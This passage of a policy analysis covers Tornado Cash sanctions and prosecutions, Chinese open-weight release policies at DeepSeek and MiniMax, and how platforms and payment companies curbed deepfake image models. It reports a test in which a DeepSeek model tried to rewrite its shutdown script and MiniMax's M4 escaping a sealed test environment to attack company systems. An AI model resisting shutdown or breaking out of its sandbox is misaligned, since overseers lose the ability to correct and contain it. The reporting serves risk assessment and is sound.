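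The two studies also disagree about the money in the pools, which matters because a larger pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that people rushed to withdraw at first, but deposits built up again during 2023. All but the largest pool held more on average after the sanctions than before. This comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes the months when the pools were new and nearly empty. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a lasting decline, with the Ethereum pools starting at more than 200,000 ETH and losing over two-thirds of it within 18 months. But the deposits and withdrawals in their table imply that about 148,000 ETH remained in June 2025, so either the decline was smaller or much of the money came back. A pool's balance can recover while traffic stays low if the remaining users leave their deposits in longer.

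### Who kept processing the transactions

A Tornado Cash payment takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Ethermine had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other company, but it stopped processing them after the announcement. Ethereum changed its system that September, and specialist companies called builders now assemble most blocks. Relays pass the blocks on to proposers, who choose which to add.

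Several relays promised to exclude sanctioned transactions, and at first they handled more than 80% of the blocks made this way. But *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) reports that all of them let some through. The practical effect was to delay sanctioned transactions. Their median wait was 14.9 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for ordinary ones, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how operators profit from ordering transactions.

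Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 of the largest builders, which made 79% of Ethereum's blocks. On their fitted trend, the share of blocks containing a Tornado Cash transaction rose from about 0.7% in September 2022 to 1.4% in August 2023. Some of that increase reflects returning users rather than more willing builders. On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Nearly all the transactions that the 12 builders still processed were handled by one company, Titan Builder, which had made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks since it started that February.

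The builders' reaction suggests that many had been waiting to learn whether the law applied to them. Proposers reacted differently. The two largest, which together proposed 40% of blocks, accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did.

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the holdouts acted on principle, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15–23% less in priority fees, the extra sums users offer for faster service. That doesn't quite follow. A builder deciding whether to add a transaction compares the same block with and without it, and adding the transaction brings in another fee.

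They also think Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it depends on so few builders. But if 89% of builders refuse a transaction, it waits about nine blocks on average, or less than two minutes. A Tornado Cash user needs only one willing builder, just as the buyer of dangerous DNA needed only one lax seller. To block the transactions altogether, governments would need every builder to cooperate, as well as every proposer able to assemble its own blocks.

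### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

Six users, with financial support from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost in Texas, but the Fifth Circuit reversed on 26 November 2024. The court had to decide whether the pools were property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for three judges, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes the power to keep others from using it. He concluded that the pools are not property because nobody can keep anyone from using them.

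The Treasury replied that its rules define property to include contracts and services. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, whereas a contract with the pools would have only one party. He also treated the pools as a tool that people use to provide a service, rather than as a service themselves. The Treasury also argued that the project earned fees from the pools, but Willett found that any such fees came from a separate register of helpers, which its managers could still change.

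The ruling covers only the programs that nobody can change, which were at least 20 of the 53 addresses on the list. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could face sanctions. It relied on the wording of a statute, not the Constitution, and suggested that Congress might update the law. The ruling also gives developers a perverse incentive to give up the ability to upgrade their code, which they could use to repair a flaw or shut out a thief. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that keeping this ability may expose the code to sanctions.

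On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list, including the parts that the ruling would have let it keep listed. It cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe, and did not concede that the listing had been unlawful. It argued that the lawsuit was now pointless. The plaintiffs still wanted a judgment, according to the law firm Paul Hastings, and in April the Texas court gave them one, barring the Treasury from enforcing the original listing. Cristodaro and colleagues found little or no rebound in use over the next three months.

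### Prosecuting the developers

Governments could still prosecute the people behind the software. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible for a tool he had helped design, which worked as intended. He appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

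American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025, and the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, which left prosecutors free to seek a retrial. Semenov did not appear for trial. The Treasury had sanctioned him by name, and the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that the Treasury kept him on its sanctions list when it removed the software.

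Prosecutors stressed that Storm had run and paid for the website, profited from the project, and carried on after learning that North Korea was using it. His case therefore involved more than publishing code, whose status as speech the courts were already debating in the gun-file cases. Soon after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without criminal intent is not a crime. A developer who publishes a tool and stops there is therefore safer, at least in the United States, than one who keeps running a service around it. The law is much clearer for someone who holds customers' money. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

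### Lawful users, criminals and programmers

Lawful users probably account for most of the decline. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering. If Tornado Cash's traffic was similar, then even if every criminal had left, that would explain only about a third of the fall in transactions. One of the plaintiffs, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, began using it after somebody connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. Americans with money in the pools needed a government licence to withdraw it legally. People who had never used the mixer could also break the rules by accident, as Fortune (2022) pointed out, because anyone can send ether to a stranger's address without asking.

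Criminals lost some of their cover when fewer people used the pools, and exchanges became warier of money that came from them. But the sanctions couldn't stop criminals from withdrawing, and thieves who are already breaking the law have less to fear from sanctions than law-abiding users do. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in March 2024 that the Lazarus Group had returned to Tornado Cash.

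Programmers risked losing their accounts overnight or going to prison, and for several weeks they did not know whether merely sharing the code was an offence. Later rulings and statements removed some of that uncertainty, but too late for anyone who had already abandoned lawful privacy work. Nobody has measured how many people did so.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Like a developer that has published an AI model's weights, the founders of Tornado Cash could not recall their software after 2020 or block a particular user. Companies that offer convenient access to either technology can still reduce casual use by restricting that access.

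The legal parallel is weaker. Each pool is a single shared program that nobody controls, but a downloaded model is a file on somebody's disk, and the disk's owner can delete it or refuse to share it. A court could therefore accept the Fifth Circuit's definition of property and still find that a particular copy of a model meets it.

Tornado Cash is also much easier to monitor than a model running on someone's own computer. Every deposit and withdrawal appears on a public ledger, so economists could measure the effect of the sanctions. Each also needs an outside company or operator to process it, which gave the Treasury somebody to pressure. A person running a model on their own computer needs no one's help with each request and leaves no public record, so officials might not know whether a restriction had reduced use by three-quarters or not at all.

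The mixer also needs many users to hide any one of them. Anyone can copy its code and launch a rival, but the new pools start empty and provide no anonymity until other people join. Scaring away lawful users therefore makes the tool less useful to criminals too. A copied AI model, by contrast, works as well as the original from the first day, even if only one person uses it.

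## Chinese developers that set conditions on releasing model weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can decide whether to release them, in which version and after what tests. The founders of Tornado Cash no longer had this kind of control over their software after 2020. In December 2026 two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, announced limits on what they will release. No treaty required this, though each had earlier signed a more general pledge.

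### The pledges of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary and backed by the British and South Korean governments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, but two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. All three have released open-weight models.

The signatories promised to look for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below that level. If they couldn't, they would not develop or deploy the model. They were to publish this in a safety framework before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In December 2025, METR, an American research group that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

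China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing, organised a separate pledge in December 2024. The first seventeen signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which have all released open weights. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and study the risks of advanced AI. The pledge did not require them to publish a framework or name a level of risk at which they would stop a release, so it is hard to say who has kept it.

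The third text, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, is a template that nobody signs. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that releases open-weight models itself, published it in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no developer should cross. The laboratory published its own test results alongside the framework and found no model over a red line. The framework has since had some influence. DeepSeek's new policy refers to red-line categories from the framework's second version, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

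### What DeepSeek promised

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for example because it copies or improves itself.

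DeepSeek will approve hosted service and open weights separately, so a model can pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. It will test every model it plans to open in all four areas without the filters on its website and programming interface (API), because those filters do not come with the download (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

DeepSeek's tests cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the measures against harm work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek treats a model that is able to deceive differently from one that is inclined to. That distinction makes sense for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. It is less reassuring about misuse, because users can retrain the model.

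DeepSeek then compares the model with those already available and puts it in one of three tiers:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the usual safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its red lines, take measures to reduce it, consider releasing the model in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
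- L3 models match or beat the best closed ones. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and staff record that finding in writing. The committee must approve these releases too.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each risk area. A model with middling overall scores could therefore be L3 for biology and L1 for everything else. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

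The safety margin at L3 is the strictest condition and also the vaguest. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, although all the committee's permanent members work for the company, which wants to release models.

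The strictest tier, L3, may rarely apply. In July the best open models were still months behind closed ones in hacking, and a model in that position is L2 at most. L3 would start to apply to hacking if DeepSeek caught up with the closed models.

### How a rival's release can lower the tier

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, when the strongest open-weight model scores 55 and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek's model is L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If Zhipu publishes a model that scores 65 before the committee meets, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 because it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can then publish it after an ordinary assessment, although it is just as dangerous as before.

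The boundary between L2 and L3 moves in the same way. A model that scores 82 is L3 while the best closed model scores 80. If an American company then releases one that scores 90, the same model becomes L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to show a safety margin to publish it. (The scores are invented, and DeepSeek has not tied its tiers to any single test.)

A reasonable argument for this approach is that if attackers can already download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one protects hardly anyone, and the public loses whatever good it would have done. Similarly, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts companies from its security commitment for models that are less capable than one anybody can download.

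The argument assumes that the second model adds nothing. But a weaker model may be smaller and run on cheaper hardware, so more people could use the skill. It may also be good at a step where the stronger one is poor. And if several developers adopt the same rule, only the company that advances the frontier faces a strict review, while the rest can release similar models under ordinary procedures. One careless developer could then lower the review tier for all the careful ones, a variant of the free-rider problem among DNA sellers. A fixed limit, such as a refusal to publish any model that can carry out a certain attack unaided, would stay the same regardless of what rivals released.

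### Who outside DeepSeek can check

DeepSeek describes its policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy gives no outside body the right to inspect test results or attend the committee, so outsiders can check compliance before a release only if DeepSeek invites them. DeepSeek has promised that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model. It has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision.

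DeepSeek and Alibaba have argued that leading AI firms should adopt independent verification, according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. DeepSeek's own policy does not include independent verification.

Open weights are unusually easy to check after release. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests without filters and compare the model with its rivals, whereas Geneva Call had no comparable way to check a commander's private stock of mines. If a tester showed that DeepSeek had put a model in too low a tier, it would be too late to stop the release, but the finding could damage DeepSeek's reputation and influence its next decision.

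In one such test, released about a week before the policy, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Testing only the hosted version would have missed most of that behaviour, which supports DeepSeek's decision to test without filters. The result probably did not prompt the policy, since a company needs more than a week to write rules like these and set up a committee. The test was also staged, so the 40% does not estimate how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

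The British and American government tests of Chinese models earlier in 2026 also examined the models, not how companies decide to release them. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded AI companies' safety practices in December 2025. It gave Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or lower, and Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. DeepSeek's policy should improve its grade for having written rules, but the company has not yet announced holding back a model because of them.

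### MiniMax and M4

MiniMax has gone further in one respect by restricting an actual model. It announced M4 on the day DeepSeek published its policy and said the weights would follow in a few weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, and MiniMax (2026) places it ahead of other Chinese and open models on most of the tasks examined.

MiniMax left some of M4's abilities out of the general version and will provide them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the model discovered and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code during MiniMax's own tests. It also combined several flaws to escape from a sealed test environment and attack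 the company's infrastructure, after which MiniMax strengthened its defences.

CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), which relies on another outlet's report, says the public version of M4 has weaker cyberattack skills than the restricted "cyber edition", and that MiniMax is keeping a separate model, MIM, internal. In research published on 20 November, MIM found practical attacks on several encryption schemes, but not on widely used standards such as AES and RSA. MiniMax published the attack code but not the model, and researchers can apply for access by email. Ma credits M4 with breaking encryption schemes, whereas CoinLab credits MIM, so it is unclear how much of that ability M4 has.

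How long M4's restriction lasts will depend on how MiniMax weakened the model. If MiniMax trained M4 to decline certain requests, users will probably undo that as easily as they have with other open models. If M4 never learned the skill, or MiniMax removed it thoroughly, users would have to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and a lot of computing for a model this large. Once outsiders have the weights, they can test this by trying to restore the skill and recording how much data and computing that takes.

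MiniMax's approach may withhold less than DeepSeek's strictest rule, which applies at L3 and may leave the public with no weights at all. MiniMax plans to publish the model but withhold one kind of skill, so most users would lose nothing they wanted. But MiniMax has announced no general rule that outsiders could use to predict what it will do with the next model. Ma reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new restrictions to curb misuse.

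### What Beijing asks of open releases

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must register it with the internet regulator. By April 2025 the register had 3,739 entries from about 2,353 firms, according to an article on MEXC. The rules exempt those who develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so publishing weights for others to run does not by itself require registration. According to the same article, the vague definition of a covered service makes it hard for a small open-source team to know whether it is exempt.

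Export rules affect open releases more directly. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The notice from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, much as American law does.

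New open releases qualify for automatic licences, and the ministry expects approval almost as soon as a company files, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API or an app is not, according to 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The American directive against Anthropic treated remote use as an export.

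Unlike the US Commerce Department's general rule on published material, the draft would require a licence for the first posting of a listed model, though the licence might be automatic. Officials would know about the release beforehand and could tighten the procedure later without a new law.

According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, a model counts as large if it reaches 10^26 training operations, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten in performance. M4 therefore qualifies by size. Stan cites an October announcement by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The two companies that announced limits in December were therefore the first two that state media named as cleared.

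The draft would ban some exports, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. The commerce ministry justifies this partly by the danger that "non-state actors" might obtain such tools. The US Treasury Secretary described the purpose of talks with China in similar terms. The draft's effect will depend heavily on how officials classify a general-purpose model that can also write attack code.

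Chinese policy supports openness but does not rule out restrictions. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as an unresolved tension, and infers from the continuing releases that officials did not yet consider them an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches the platforms that dissidents would need. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a likelier reason. Earlier in July, analysts had told Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that stricter rules might be close. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued publicly at about the same time that security comes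 from openness, not barriers.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission counts a public download as an offer. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

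Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use under a free and open licence. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. These providers must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese limit. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model against simulated attackers, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there for officials to contact.

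The European limit is now low enough that M4 may well exceed it. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of one). M4 uses 66 billion weights per token, so each token of training text takes about 400 billion operations. MiniMax added another 20% in a later stage of training. On these figures, M4 passes the European limit if it was trained on more than about 21 trillion tokens, and other large Chinese models have used 15 to 36 trillion. To reach the Chinese limit by computing alone, M4 would have needed about 210 trillion.

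The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is the only outside body described here with legal power to examine DeepSeek's tests without DeepSeek's consent, and it has that power only if the model counts as a systemic risk. It would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

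Chinese companies have responded in different ways. None was among the first signatories, in August 2025, of the code of practice that helps providers show they comply. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, a 2024 open-weight model, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. DeepSeek's policy looks more like preparation to comply. Signatories to the code are told to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy covers the same four, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. It also uses the European term "systemic risk" and has risk tiers and safety margins, which the code also calls for.

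### Why the companies accepted limits

Both companies plausibly fear misuse. MiniMax watched its own model attack its systems. Public reports had linked a DeepSeek model to the autumn break-ins at South Korean banks, and a worse attack could bring bans abroad or punishment at home. But fear of misuse alone doesn't explain the relative tiers, because the damage an attacker can do with a model doesn't depend on what Zhipu or another developer has recently released. The tiers fit a company that also worries about blame, since nobody can accuse it of giving attackers a new capability if a stronger model is already available.

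DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to withhold weights. Webster explains that open weights brought Chinese developers attention, staff and investors, and spared them from using scarce chips to serve every user. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many of them started by building on Meta's open Llama model while they were trying to catch up. A company that has caught up has more to sell, and DeepSeek could charge for access on its own servers to models that compete with the best closed ones. The L3 rule could hold back the weights of those same models. Outsiders could not easily tell whether DeepSeek had withheld them for safety or for commercial reasons, particularly if it keeps its analysis private.

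The commercial explanation is weaker for MiniMax. It plans to give away what it considers the best open model and withhold only the attack skills, which it would restrict to Chinese institutions even though foreign security firms would presumably pay well for them. This restriction fits Beijing's wishes, because the October draft singles out malicious code and the discovery of software flaws. No public order to MiniMax is known, and Ma's report describes the new limits as "self-initiated". But a company that needs a licence for each large release has good reason to anticipate what officials want.

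Foreign market rules probably influenced the form of DeepSeek's policy more than the decision to have one. The policy closely resembles the European code, and DeepSeek published it four months after the Commission's powers took effect. Earlier foreign restrictions gave DeepSeek little reason to limit its weights. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that blocked the DeepSeek app or banned it from official devices, but they objected to how the app handled users' data. Someone who runs the weights privately sends DeepSeek no data, so those bans, if anything, made open weights more attractive.

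## Hosting sites, payment companies and licences: limits on people who use downloaded models

DeepSeek and MiniMax can decide what to publish but cannot control who uses the weights afterwards. Other companies still have some influence over that use, because most people get a model from a hosting site, many run it on a rented computer, and the businesses that provide these services need a payment company. Image models offer the best evidence of what these intermediaries can do, because people have run them at home since 2022 and used them on a large scale to make sexual pictures of real people.

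### How a downloaded model reaches its user

Someone who wants an open-weight model usually downloads it for free from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, sometimes after accepting a licence. A free program then loads the weights and takes requests. The hosting site can delete the model or ban the person who uploaded it.

A user whose computer is too small can rent one from a cloud company, which can close the account. Some companies also run downloaded models for customers and charge per image. Payment companies process these charges and any subscriptions the hosting site sells. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the businesses behind AI-made sexual images, also includes the services that supply web addresses and let people sign in.

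Running a very large language model such as Kimi K3 usually involves all three intermediaries, since hardly anyone owns a big enough server. A small image model needs only the hosting site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) puts the graphics memory needed for SDXL, a popular image model, at 8 gigabytes, which many gaming computers have. Someone with such a computer doesn't need to rent one or pay anyone, and can disconnect from the internet after downloading the files. If a friend supplies the files on a USB stick, the user doesn't need the hosting site either.

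Users can also change what a model produces by adding a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adjusts the larger model, for example to reproduce one person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found uploaders who had trained a LoRA on as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial that gave the training time as 15 minutes.

### How many models imitate real people

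Civitai, an American site for sharing modified image models, opened in November 2022. Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They counted 34,439 models with about 14.9 million downloads, and 80% of the models were LoRAs. The models came from 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975.

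Uploaders decided whether to apply the tag, and one "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers made no images, so they measured how available the models were. This doesn't show how much abuse people committed with them, because one download might produce no pictures or thousands.

The researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular model families. They dropped the least-used ones and labelled the other 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 imitated a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Only 197 were on Hugging Face. A separate survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), flagged 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai files as imitations of real people, which is close to the first Oxford count.

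Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages but allowed AI models of those people. Users got around this rule by downloading a model of a person's face and another of a sexual act, then combining the two on their own computers or rented ones (Maiberg 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

### What the payment companies demanded

Model downloads from Civitai were free. The site made money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency that people spent to generate images on its servers. A payment company therefore had no leverage over people who had downloaded a model, but it could cut off the income that kept the site running.

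OctoML, which provided computing for Civitai's image generator, had already used similar leverage when it ended the relationship after an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media.

Civitai (2025) told its users that payment processors had ordered it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. On 23 April the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

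These concessions weren't enough for the processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave users three days' warning that cards would stop working, but the processor left a day early. On 22 May Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) presents this as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Payment pressure was not the only reason for the ban, since the notice also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week.

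The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October Civitai got card payments back, but only for a separate site without sexual content. The original site kept its sexual material and took other payments, such as cryptocurrency. Sogni, a competitor, says on its marketing page *Civitai alternative* that the sexual material moved in April 2026 to a separate address that takes only cryptocurrency.

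Civitai refused the payment processors' first demand, to remove all sexual content, and lost more than half its paying customers as a result. It did remove models made to depict real people, which did the most direct harm and were also at risk from new laws. In July 2025 a rival, Tensor.Art, restricted both sexual and celebrity models, also citing payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

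### How much of the removed material came back

Users began copying Civitai's models before the site could delete them. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the Oxford count, though Civitai had gained more models since December and people may have saved others elsewhere. One member of the archiving effort told 404 Media that many thousands could not be saved. The ban probably removed most of these models from the best-known sites, at least for a time.

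Hugging Face's rules forbid content published without the consent of the people it represents. But the Oxford team observed that the site seemed to act mainly when somebody complained, and a private person may never learn that a model of them exists.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, tracked the copying of models across eight hosting sites up to May 2026. They found 23,947 image models that uploaders openly advertised for a use that at least one major host restricts. Most were for pornography, and many copied copyrighted characters. One of the eight sites is an archive that collects models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. It added 79% of its April 2025 models on the 24th, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of the models in the study, and Civitai had removed 997 of those (12%) from its own pages.

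Wang and colleagues used a keyword search, which found 935 models of real people whose descriptions advertised a restricted use. The earlier Oxford count of 34,439 included everything under one tag, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the number of models had fallen.

Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for sexual images. Through those posts and the guides they linked to, the researchers found 1,451 models explicitly meant for sexual content. Nearly all (98.7%) came through a single archive site, and the original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once. Deletion had done little to keep the models from these users, though people on such a board are the most likely to know where to find them.

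Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them, mostly to pages with no description. Hugging Face could find and close those accounts with existing technology, but their owners could move to a more permissive host.

Removing models of specific people also matters less now that some newer image editors and video generators need only one photograph of the victim. Deleting every celebrity LoRA does nothing for victims who aren't celebrities. Cui and colleagues found that non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the sexual images and videos on the board.

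### Payment companies as unelected censors

Civitai never named the processor that left, and its users had no way to appeal. Similar pressure has affected work that depicts no real person. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the Japanese site suspended artists over such work in September 2026, including posts that were years old, and openly blamed "concerns raised by payment processors". 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* makes a similar complaint about pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, but distinguishes that case from Civitai, where people used the models to harm others.

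Enforcement is also uneven. A spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, told 404 Media that the payment company Stripe bans sex workers while profiting from sales on AI sites that exploit their images. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard for discrimination.

Payment companies have reasons to be cautious. They may face lawsuits if they handle money from abuse, and in 2022 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case against Visa over payments to Pornhub's owner. A private company can also generally choose its customers. But a few card networks dominate the business, so a website can't easily switch to another, and a refusal can work much like a ban. The payment companies moved faster than any legislature, and Civitai had resisted removing models of real people for years. Their speed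 is easier to defend when they act against sexual images of people who never agreed to them than when they act against fiction that is legal. If they published their rules, gave reasons for their decisions and allowed appeals, they would remove much of the objection and keep their power to act.

### Restrictions in model licences

A developer can also try to bind users directly, through the licence that comes with the weights. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow people to use, change and share a model but forbid listed purposes. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in 2022 under one of these licences, which prohibits uses such as exploiting children, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

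Meta's licences for its Llama models work similarly. Users agree not to use the models for purposes such as developing weapons or malware. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out needs Meta's permission to use it. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the right to use the model and must delete it.

The restrictions often disappear as people modify and share models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues audited 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub in 2025. In 35.5% of the cases where a project took in a model, the project's owners replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced the family trees of 1.86 million Hugging Face models the same year and also found that licences tend to become more permissive, often in breach of the original terms. Both studies measured the stated licence terms,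 not how people used the models. A user may carelessly drop a restriction and still use the model harmlessly, or copy the restriction faithfully and ignore it.

Software safeguards work no better against people who intend to misuse a model. Wang and colleagues found 1,141 complete models advertised for restricted uses. Only 45 included a standard filter for harmful images, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

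No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for breaking a use restriction in a model licence. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said this was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no practical way to stop them. In 2023 Meta did send copyright notices to take down copies of its leaked first Llama model, but those concerned unauthorised copying rather than how people used the model.

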